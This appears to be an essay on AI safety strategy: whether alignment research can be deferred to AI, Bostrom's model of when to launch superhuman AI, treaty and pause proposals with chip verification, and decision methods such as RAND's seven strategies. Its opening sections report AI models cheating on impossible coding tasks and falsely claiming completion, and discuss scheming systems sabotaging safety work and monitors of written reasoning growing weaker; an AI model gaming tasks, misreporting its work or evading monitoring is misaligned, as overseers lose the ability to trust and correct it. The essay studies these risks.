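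AIs cheat more often when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. That is a bad sign for alignment research, where the most valuable thing an AI could report might be that it found no solution.

### Research that is hard to check

All of these experiments used a score to measure success. The technical report on the April study concludes that automated research is "already practical" for problems of this kind, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good tests. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

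Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify the result, as they can with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity corrected them. In alignment, people could discover such a mistake by releasing a misaligned AI.

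One such task is deciding what a model's behavior in a harmless test implies about its behavior when it could do real damage. Another is combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds that a new model is safe start out even, and each of ten studies doubles them. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same untested theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one study. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the model is unsafe. An assessment that treated the studies as independent could therefore be overconfident even if each study was correct within its scope.

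Human researchers face the same difficulties, so these alone are not reasons to prefer human research. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in research done by AI will be harder to spot. Training AI to win human approval removes the errors people notice but not the ones they miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. They may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. People may have to review far more papers than they can read properly, and they may not be able to understand some of the arguments.

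Developers hope AI can help people check AI. In a debate, for instance, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. However, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't tell which contains the error. DeepMind has published a form of debate that makes progress on this problem. But Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods still don't deal properly with evidence that shares hidden assumptions, and some of the smaller questions will remain matters of judgement.

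More help from AI doesn't always make people better judges. Shah and Farquhar report that when DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written answers, evidence found by an AI helped a lot. But adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy. Reviewing alignment research would be much harder than checking facts.

Trusting the first AI systems that do safety research is a separate problem, because a scheming system could sabotage the work. If each generation helps to approve the next, one bad approval could also make later approvals unreliable. If each approval has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 82%. At 95% per approval, it falls to 60%.

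DeepMind's approach includes treating a model like an employee who might be disloyal, with limited access and constant monitoring. If the monitoring works, this could let developers use models they only partly trust to do safety research. But one form of monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning, already works less well on stronger models, and Pachocki adds that these models can do more without writing anything down.

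### Keeping people in the research

Weston and Foerster (2025), writing at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI to do research with people at every stage, from choosing the problem to analysing the results, rather than hand the research over to it. People would learn from the AI as it improved and would have more chances to steer it. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They propose new tests of how well a model collaborates, since companies have improved other skills, such as programming, by measuring and training them directly.

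Their paper is a position paper with no experiments, but Anthropic's April study gives it some support. When people gave each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, the agents did much better than when they all started from the same place. Without this help, they quickly settled on similar ideas. But the results got worse when people prescribed a detailed workflow.

The claim that collaboration is safer seems stronger than the claim that it is faster. By Amdahl's law, the steps people do will increasingly limit overall speed as AI speeds up the rest. Once AI no longer needs much help, a company that keeps people in every step will fall behind one that doesn't. Collaboration is therefore easy to recommend now, while agents still need frequent correction, but companies may need an agreement or a law to continue it later.

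### Which problems can wait

Some people would defer work on almost every problem except alignment. They reason that if superhuman AI is misaligned, no other problem will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a problem can wait only if it will not arise before AI can help with it and the opportunity to solve it will not close before then.

If AI soon makes the search for new drugs much faster, it will find far more than people now find by hand, and nothing will prevent it from finding the same drugs too. Searching by hand now still helps patients until then, but it makes little difference afterward.

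Preventing a seizure of power can't be left to later AI because the danger comes too early. A small group in a government or company could use AI of intermediate ability to take control. More capable AI might later know how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that AI too.

If the United States and China wait too long to agree to share the benefits of superhuman AI, they will lose the opportunity. While neither country knows who will get there first, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Negotiations can also take years, and better AI advisers wouldn't necessarily shorten them much.

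AI can do only part of the work of alignment. Later generations of AI may be able to help, but before that, people have to make the first AI systems that do research trustworthy enough to use.

Early work can also make deferral more practical. Civil servants in sensitive posts in America and Britain can't easily use the best publicly available AI, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends changing the rules and training staff now. Governments could postpone some problems too. If they agreed not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, they could wait for better advice before deciding who owns what there.

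### Whether the companies are improvising

The harshest critics of deferral think it is an excuse for having no plan. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, Larsen and colleagues say the industry has convinced itself that controlling superhuman AI "can be figured out on the fly". They don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the danger. If they are right, AIs doing safety research could find a solution, and still nobody would slow down to use it.

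The developers concede much of this. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to get safely to fully self-improving, aligned AI. It plans to strengthen alignment and monitoring as capabilities grow, and to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He wants governments or other outside bodies to enforce minimum safety standards for continued development.

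DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies more on gradual progress. It assumes that AI's abilities don't usually jump suddenly, so the risks it covers shouldn't take developers by surprise. It rejects waiting to observe severe harms before dealing with them, and recommends some investment in slower research that might provide greater safety. But it describes itself as a roadmap with many open problems.

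These answers show that the companies have thought about the problem, but not that AI will solve it in time. They also assume that the companies can slow down if safety research falls behind. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. It notes that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." AI might help design inspections, but rival governments would still have to agree to them. Anyone who plans to defer alignment therefore has a strong reason to start working now on ways to slow AI down.

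## Whether to delay superhuman AI, and for how long

Slowing AI down would give safety work more time, but it would also postpone any benefits of superhuman AI. About 170,000 people die each day, and an aligned superhuman AI might find cures for much of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), who also wrote *Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed attempt to weigh this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison between building superhuman AI and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die without it. Waiting for a better surgeon could make the operation safer, but the patient may die before one is found.

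Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He begins with a choice between launching superhuman AI immediately and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes, medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of death *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

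(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The 1,400 years do most of the work here. If superhuman AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

### When to launch

People could also launch superhuman AI later, after more safety research. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *P* the risk that a launch now would kill everyone. Research reduces *P* at a rate *k*.

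Someone who waits another year has a chance *m*₀ of dying first and missing the launch, which would have been worth (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years on average. In return, the launch becomes safer, which is worth *kP*/*m*₁ years, and the person also gets to live through the year of waiting. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss equals the gain:

*m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ = *kP*/*m*₁ + 1.

Solving for *P* gives the rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

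*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and *k* at 0.1, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Bostrom's Appendix A contains the same rule in a different form. His figure for this case is 9.4 years because he has the risk fall by exactly 10% a year, which is slightly faster. The inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the present risk or how quickly research reduces it.

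The starting risk affects only how long people must wait before the risk is low enough, so it doesn't appear in the rule. The table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives 14.3 years, but a reader who re-ran the model got 31.4, and the formula also gives 31.4.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
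|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A long delay is unnecessary if research is very fast, and hardly worth the deaths that would occur during the wait if research is very slow.

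### What drives the answer

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. That rate follows from 40 remaining years of life only if people are equally likely to die at any age, whereas most deaths come late in life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the rule puts the launch at a risk of about 7%, after 20 years instead of nine. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still much longer than nine.

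The answer changes even more for somebody who cares only about existential catastrophe. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, and that a successful launch would end them. Then *m*₀ is 0.001 and *m*₁ is zero. Under the rule, people should launch when the risk falls to about 1%, which takes 39 years if it starts at 50%. The total chance of catastrophe, including the years of waiting, would be about 5%, compared with about 20% if people launched after nine and a half years. But at the death rate Bostrom uses, more than 60% of the people alive today would die before the launch. He left an analysis of this kind for future work.

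The 39-year wait depends on the world being fairly safe in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the wait would shrink to 17 years. Some of those dangers could come from AI that already exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when a laboratory should pause, includes the harm its current system might do during the pause. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if that month's research reduces future danger by more than the wait adds. A pause therefore carries more risk if it begins after AI has become dangerous to keep running.

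Other changes affect the nine-year answer less. Bostrom gets 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. He gets 6.7 years if life after the launch would also be twice as good, and 8.4 years if extra years matter less to people the more of them they have. The answer is much less stable when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the 3% discount alone changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

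The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has little time to wait for safer AI, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

### Hurrying first and pausing late

Safety research may not advance steadily. Researchers can study only weaker systems until human-level AI is ready. They can then test that AI and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress that fades as they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years until the system is ready, then at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year or less after that.

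If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 39% when the system is ready, 27% after the first 3.6 months of the pause and 20% a year later. In the model, that is the best time to launch, 1.3 years into the pause. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get the system ready quickly and then take care over launching it. In many of his scenarios, people who could bring human-level AI forward should do so, because the burst of safety progress would also come sooner.

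Nobody knows whether there will be such a burst. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra quickly found faults in a finished model, as Bostrom would expect, but OpenAI did not announce a fix. The advice to hurry also doesn't account for lead times. In Bostrom's model, giving up five years of early work loses only five years of slow research, which is a small loss. The loss is much larger if people needed those years to train inspectors or negotiate the treaty that would make the later pause possible.

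Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. The developer launches soon if the system passes and waits if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

### Criticisms of the model

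The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI but finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations and counts people's well-being instead of what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers of superhuman AI should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand that everyone agree.

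In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend the paper's moral standpoint as correct, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated view, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic seems right, since human extinction in Bostrom's model is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and few voters or politicians would agree with that.

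Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the best wait. One reader re-ran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, while these people could still expect to live another thousand years.

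Another reader pointed out that the first calculation would also approve of killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom answers that the calculation is meant to show only whether a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. Killing people on purpose may also be worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

Several readers objected that superhuman AI isn't the only way to extend lives. Bostrom agrees that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks even his standpoint would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people were safe both individually and collectively. Readers also doubted that everybody would live longer, since a few rich people or countries might keep the treatments to themselves. This would weaken the case for haste, because not everyone who took the risk would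 share the reward.

Under the basic rule, a society that re-ran the model every year would not get the answer "wait three years" forever. The risk at which to launch stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling, so the actual risk eventually reaches that level. Bostrom does think politics could cause endless delay, if the people in charge are always healthy, have decades left to live and prefer to leave the decision to their successors.

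### Two plans for a delay

A leading company could pause on its own until a rival caught up. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he estimates current leads at a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his scenario. A government could order a longer pause in its own country, but it might exempt military work, and rivals abroad would continue. Two detailed plans therefore start with an agreement between the United States and China.

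Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published the text of a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore try to bring in nearly every country, offering access to AI to those that join and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

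The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². The higher limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. If each chip did a thousand trillion useful operations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach the higher limit. People could keep using existing AI.

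The other plan is Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends. After the 2029 deal between the United States and China, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and development then pauses for five years. In *AI 2040*, superhuman AI arrives in 2030 without the deal, so the delay is ten years, about as long as Bostrom's basic rule recommends for a starting risk of 50%. Open research also helps dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

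| | Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | Before AI can automate AI research | At the level of top human experts |
| Main limit | Size of training runs | Companies scale up slowly and together |
| AI research | Bans work that leads towards superhuman AI | Public |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the cheater's newest computers |
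| Length | Possibly decades | Superhuman AI in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| End condition | Developers can build superhuman AI without the catastrophic risks | Both countries are confident that their systems are safe |

The plans differ mainly because their writers disagree about what research can achieve before the dangerous stage. Plan A uses the years with expert-level AI in much the way Bostrom recommends. Scher and colleagues think alignment research is too immature for anyone to develop AI that far, and that AI able to automate research could set off a rapid takeoff. Bostrom's rule doesn't justify their caution even with very pessimistic inputs. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, following the rule means waiting 31 years and then launching at a risk of 69%, while Scher and colleagues consider 10% unacceptable.

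Their stopping point may already be hard to reach. When they published the draft, they thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that AI progress could make it less effective. By August 2026, AI was already doing about a quarter of one leading company's research. Companies would also still have their unreleased models if a treaty were signed now, so the treaty would have to restrict how they use these models as well as what they train next.

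### Checking for cheating

Inspectors would have to verify that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody is operating hidden ones. For known data centres, the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips so they can tell whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. It also calls for tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would later allow fewer visits. In Plan A, each country moves its chips to licensed sites that the other country can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years.

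The equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. The largest data centres are difficult to conceal because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors could trace many other chips through manufacturers' sales records. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. But if the world had 20 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to finish a 10²⁴ training run in under an hour at the speed assumed above.

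Under Plan A, a secret project would have to outpace legal projects that had nearly all the chips and were still improving, at least until the pause began. Rodriguez and Cox report that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. But publishing all AI research would give the secret project everyone else's ideas. In a long freeze, it would only have to overtake legal projects that had stopped improving. The draft therefore relies more on catching every large project, and adds intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

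Some disputes would remain even with better instruments. If 5,000 chips were missing from an inventory, somebody would have to decide whether the cause was theft, an accounting error or the start of a secret programme. A government might avoid asking because it valued the treaty, or make the accusation too readily because it wanted to leave.

Plan A is also meant to make cheating pointless. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computers that the other has built since signing the deal. Rodriguez and Cox suggest that each side either give its rival a switch that destroys the computers or build them in a third country. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's machines without attacking its homeland. This is cleverer than threatening to bomb data centres, and less likely to start a war. However, hackers could target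 the switch, and a government might be tempted to use it in an unrelated quarrel.

### Why an agreement may weaken with time

A pause in AI development doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause had lasted, the more chips a country would have if it secretly resumed development, and the faster it would overtake the most advanced AI built before the pause. Its rival would then have less time to notice and respond.

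In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began on the first day of the pause, but only 5.7 if it began two years in. As this catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends the agreement's life to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules the agreement out from the start.

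Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would fail this test even with half-price monitoring. The dates mean little, because Gan assumes the countries' gains and costs instead of measuring them. The mechanism is more convincing. It works in this model only because chips keep accumulating, so a cap on total computing power would remove the time limit on a pause, though it would also restrict the ordinary services that companies run on those chips.

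Better algorithms would create a similar problem. If they cut the computing needed for a job to a third each year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 240 times as many today. Governments could lower the limit each year, but it would soon cover computers that are too small and common to track. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore ban some research too. This seems the weakest part of the draft, because ideas are far harder for inspectors to track than chips, and a small team with a new algorithm might leave little evidence. Plan A would make new ideas public so that governments can see which ones are dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the hope that people could then stop the dangerous research.

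The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. Bostrom warns that companies could then make explosive advances when the pause ended, with no chance to learn from the stages in between. Under Plan A, companies would scale up slowly and together to avoid this. The draft addresses the problem less fully, though its monitoring would still be in place when developers were allowed to resume.

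### Power and forgone benefits

An authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power. Bostrom fears that it might push the world towards totalitarianism, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. One of Bostrom's readers replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control.

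That comparison works for data centres but less well for the draft's restrictions on research, which would require some surveillance of scientists. Plan A needs such restrictions less. Under it, each country regulates its own companies and the others check the results, so there is no global regulator. Plan A gives more weight to the opposite danger, that without a deal a tiny group could control the world's only superhuman AI for some months. Bringing dozens of companies up to the frontier makes this less likely. But dozens of companies would then have AI as capable as the best human experts, and any one of them could be careless with it.

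The benefits people would forgo depend on how advanced AI is when development stops. Under the draft, they would keep today's AI. Under Plan A, they would also gain AI at the level of top experts, which might greatly speed up medical progress. But Bostrom expects such systems to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of patients. Some cures from superhuman AI would face the same delays.

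Still, a delay could mean many more deaths. At the present rate, nearly 600 million people would die in nine and a half years of waiting. If the wait lowered the risk of extinction from 50% to 19%, it would save about 2.5 billion people on average and be worthwhile even without counting future generations. If it lowered the risk from 5% to 2%, it would save only about 250 million. Someone who thinks the risk is small therefore has a serious objection to a long delay, at least if they care only about people alive today.

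Another objection is that if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom's critics answer that this objection might have been valid in 2023 but hardly applies in 2026. The escapes and deceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported since the summer strengthen that answer, though they don't show how long a pause should be.

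### Where the politics stands

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages. But public calls for limits have become more common. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The requirement for public support comes close to the consent that Häggström wants.

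In November, Altman and Brockman called for step-by-step limits on AI's capability, so part of this idea now has support within OpenAI, which is trying to build superhuman AI. Their proposal resembles Plan A's gradual increase in capability, but it has no inspectors or penalties for cheating. It could still make a treaty easier, because a government that proposed limits would have less reason to expect OpenAI to oppose the whole idea.

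Governments have promised less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, on which both plans depend, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

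On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Countries could meet that deadline with a framework much weaker than either plan. If they took the whole year, they would finish in November 2027. By then, according to the latest forecast from the group behind Plan A, AI may already be better than top human experts at virtually everything. That would be two years before the deal in the group's own scenario.

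Engineers could develop the monitoring equipment in about the same time, and they don't need a treaty to begin. Szilárd's circle likewise had a procedure for secrecy ready before other physicists agreed to it. If another accident made the United States and China willing to pause, they could act much sooner if the equipment had already been developed and tested.

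## Choosing a strategy while key facts are unknown

Before governments know how dangerous superhuman AI will be, or whether a rival would keep its word, they have to decide whether to develop monitoring equipment or negotiate a pause. Planners have several methods for choosing when such facts are missing, and these can lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

### Expected value, regret and the worst case

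The standard method is to compare plans by expected value. A planner lists the possible futures, gives each a probability, scores every plan in every future, and averages each plan's scores using the probabilities as weights. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI is near, and scores three plans from 0 to 100.

| Plan | Danger far off (80%) | Danger near (20%) | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
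|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| Prepare while developing AI | 75 | 40 | 68 | 40 | 30 |
| Pause | 50 | 70 | 54 | 50 | 50 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets in that future. If the danger is near, racing scores 0 and pausing scores 70, so racing has a regret of 70. Racing has the highest expected value, preparing has the smallest maximum regret, and pausing has the highest worst-case score.

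Calculating expected value uses everything the planner knows, including that the danger is probably far off, and prevents the mistake of planning only for the most likely case. A reader of *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which AI problems can be left until later, imagines a 50% chance that other people will do over a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. Work done today would be nearly worthless in that case, but if nobody else works on the question in the other half of cases, today's work keeps about half its value overall.

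The weakness of expected value is that it relies on estimated probabilities and scores. In the example, racing is best if the chance of near danger is below about 38%, and pausing is best above about 45%. According to Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%. The scores are just as uncertain. If racing when danger is near scores −1,000 instead of 0, because extinction is far worse than a bad policy, the expected value of racing falls from 80 to −120.

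The other two rules need no probabilities, so they make no use of good evidence about them. They would select the same plan even if the chance of near danger were one in a million. The regret rule's ranking of two plans can also change when a third is added. Suppose somebody adds a permanent ban that scores 10 if the danger is far off and 100 if it is near. The ban has a regret of 90, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best score available when the danger is near, which increases preparing's largest regret to 60. Pausing, still at 50, now has the smallest regret, although neither plan's scores have changed.

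### Plans that do tolerably in every scenario

Robust choice is less strict. The planner sets a minimum tolerable outcome and keeps only the plans that reach it in every scenario. With the minimum at 40, preparing and pausing pass and racing fails. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict how AI will develop.

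The British government has adopted this approach. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the government's science office, GO-Science, describes five contrasting futures that officials can use to test policies. The office built them by combining six "critical uncertainties" in different ways. It left out any response by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what it changes.

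Even if each of the six uncertainties had only two possible answers, they would produce 64 combinations, far more than five scenarios can cover. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five. A policy that works in each scenario could still fail in a mixture. For example, it might rely on foreign help in one scenario and a strong economy in another, and the real future might have neither.

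Robust choice is most useful for finding measures that nearly everyone should support. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps that could begin before anyone chooses among them. Backups for hospitals and power grids would be good candidates. Unfortunately, the hardest decisions, such as whether to stop training more powerful models, rarely have a no-regret option.

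### RAND's five unknowns

In September 2026 RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which bases its advice on what planners don't know. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

RAND describes seven archetypal strategies, three of which assume that people can live alongside advanced AI. Under Dominance, the United States leads development and suppresses everyone else's. Under Co-Development, it leads a consortium that includes China and builds safe superhuman AI with pooled computing power and shared governance. Preparedness relies on being able to recover from accidents and on looser cooperation, such as voluntary commitments, phased releases and incident reports.

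Three more strategies are meant to prevent dangerous AI, or at least help people survive it. A Moratorium is a verified worldwide halt to AI development above agreed thresholds. Under Deterrence, the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents other countries from continuing theirs, destroying their programmes if necessary. This differs from sabotaging a rival while racing ahead, which Delaney thought especially likely to cause escalation. Continuity of Society is for when everything else has failed. The United States would build many self-sustaining settlements in different places, hardened against AI-enabled threats, so that some people survive and keep control of their lives.

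The seventh strategy, Acceleration, is based on the view that restrictions on AI are more dangerous than AI itself, and that competition and rapid improvement will produce safety as a by-product.

The best strategy depends on five unknowns. RAND's answers, as Clark quotes them, mostly point to types of strategy, so several matches in this table are inferred from the definitions.

| Unknown | Favoured if yes | Favoured if no |
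|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Moratorium or Preparedness | Acceleration |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Dominance, Co-Development or Preparedness | Moratorium, Deterrence or Continuity of Society |
| Can states cooperate to restrain AI? | Co-Development or Moratorium | Deterrence |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Dominance, if America can keep its lead | Co-Development or Preparedness |
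| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence | Preparedness or Continuity of Society |

No single row determines the choice. If danger is close and coexistence is impossible, a Moratorium looks best, but only if states can cooperate. If they can't, Deterrence is left, and if nobody can suppress a foreign programme either, only the settlements remain. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five answers has only about a one in three chance of getting them all right, assuming the errors are independent.

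*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* also finds that the best strategy depends on the circumstances, but it uses only two variables, the difficulty of alignment and the time available. Cooperative development works best when alignment is fairly easy and timelines are long. Seeking a national advantage becomes more viable when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate.

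RAND's five questions may also leave out China's intentions, which Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats as a separate question. If China isn't racing, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, Dominance could start the race it is meant to win. A planner using RAND's list could consider China's intentions under cooperation, but could also easily miss them.

### Keeping options open

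RAND recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, in which the United States would build the ability to follow several strategies and choose among them as it learned more. RAND's goals are for the country to secure a geopolitical advantage and for humanity to survive the arrival of superhuman AI "with agency".

The strategy has four parts. The first covers safety research, tools that keep people in control, and preparing society for disruption. The second would let the government see what the most advanced AI at home and abroad can do, track the computing power behind it, and verify any future agreement. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) had already argued for something close to these two parts in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They think AI's benefits depend on conditions in which people and AI can coexist, and on enough stability between rival powers for anyone to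 create those conditions.

The third part would modernise the military and intelligence agencies. The fourth would help citizens, companies and governments respond, through better information, wider knowledge of AI and "break-glass" plans for emergencies.

The invented example shows what an open option can be worth. If the government could find out whether the danger was near before choosing, it would race in one future and pause in the other, for an expected value of

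0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94.

That is 14 points more than racing without knowing. Keeping both plans available until the answer came would therefore be worthwhile if it lost no more than 14 points. But if the warning had only a 50% chance of coming in time, and the government otherwise raced, the gain would be 7 points, and if the warning always came too late, there would be no gain.

AI policy options can expire quickly. Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop development before AI can automate AI research, and companies are already automating part of that research. A government that spends two years studying all seven strategies is in effect following Acceleration during that time, because development continues.

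Keeping options open also costs money, which Clark considers the main lesson of RAND's paper. He thinks America's present strategy is mostly Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes. Suppose each strategy needs $10 billion to become usable and the government has $20 billion. It can keep two open, but if it divides the money equally among all seven, each gets less than $3 billion and none is usable.

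Keeping one strategy available can also undermine another. Building weapons to destroy foreign data centres keeps Deterrence available, but it gives other countries a reason to hide their data centres, which makes a Moratorium harder to verify. Trying to widen America's lead keeps Dominance available but may convince China that Co-Development is a trick. Freedom of Action therefore can't preserve every strategy equally, and its supporters have to decide which ones they would give up.

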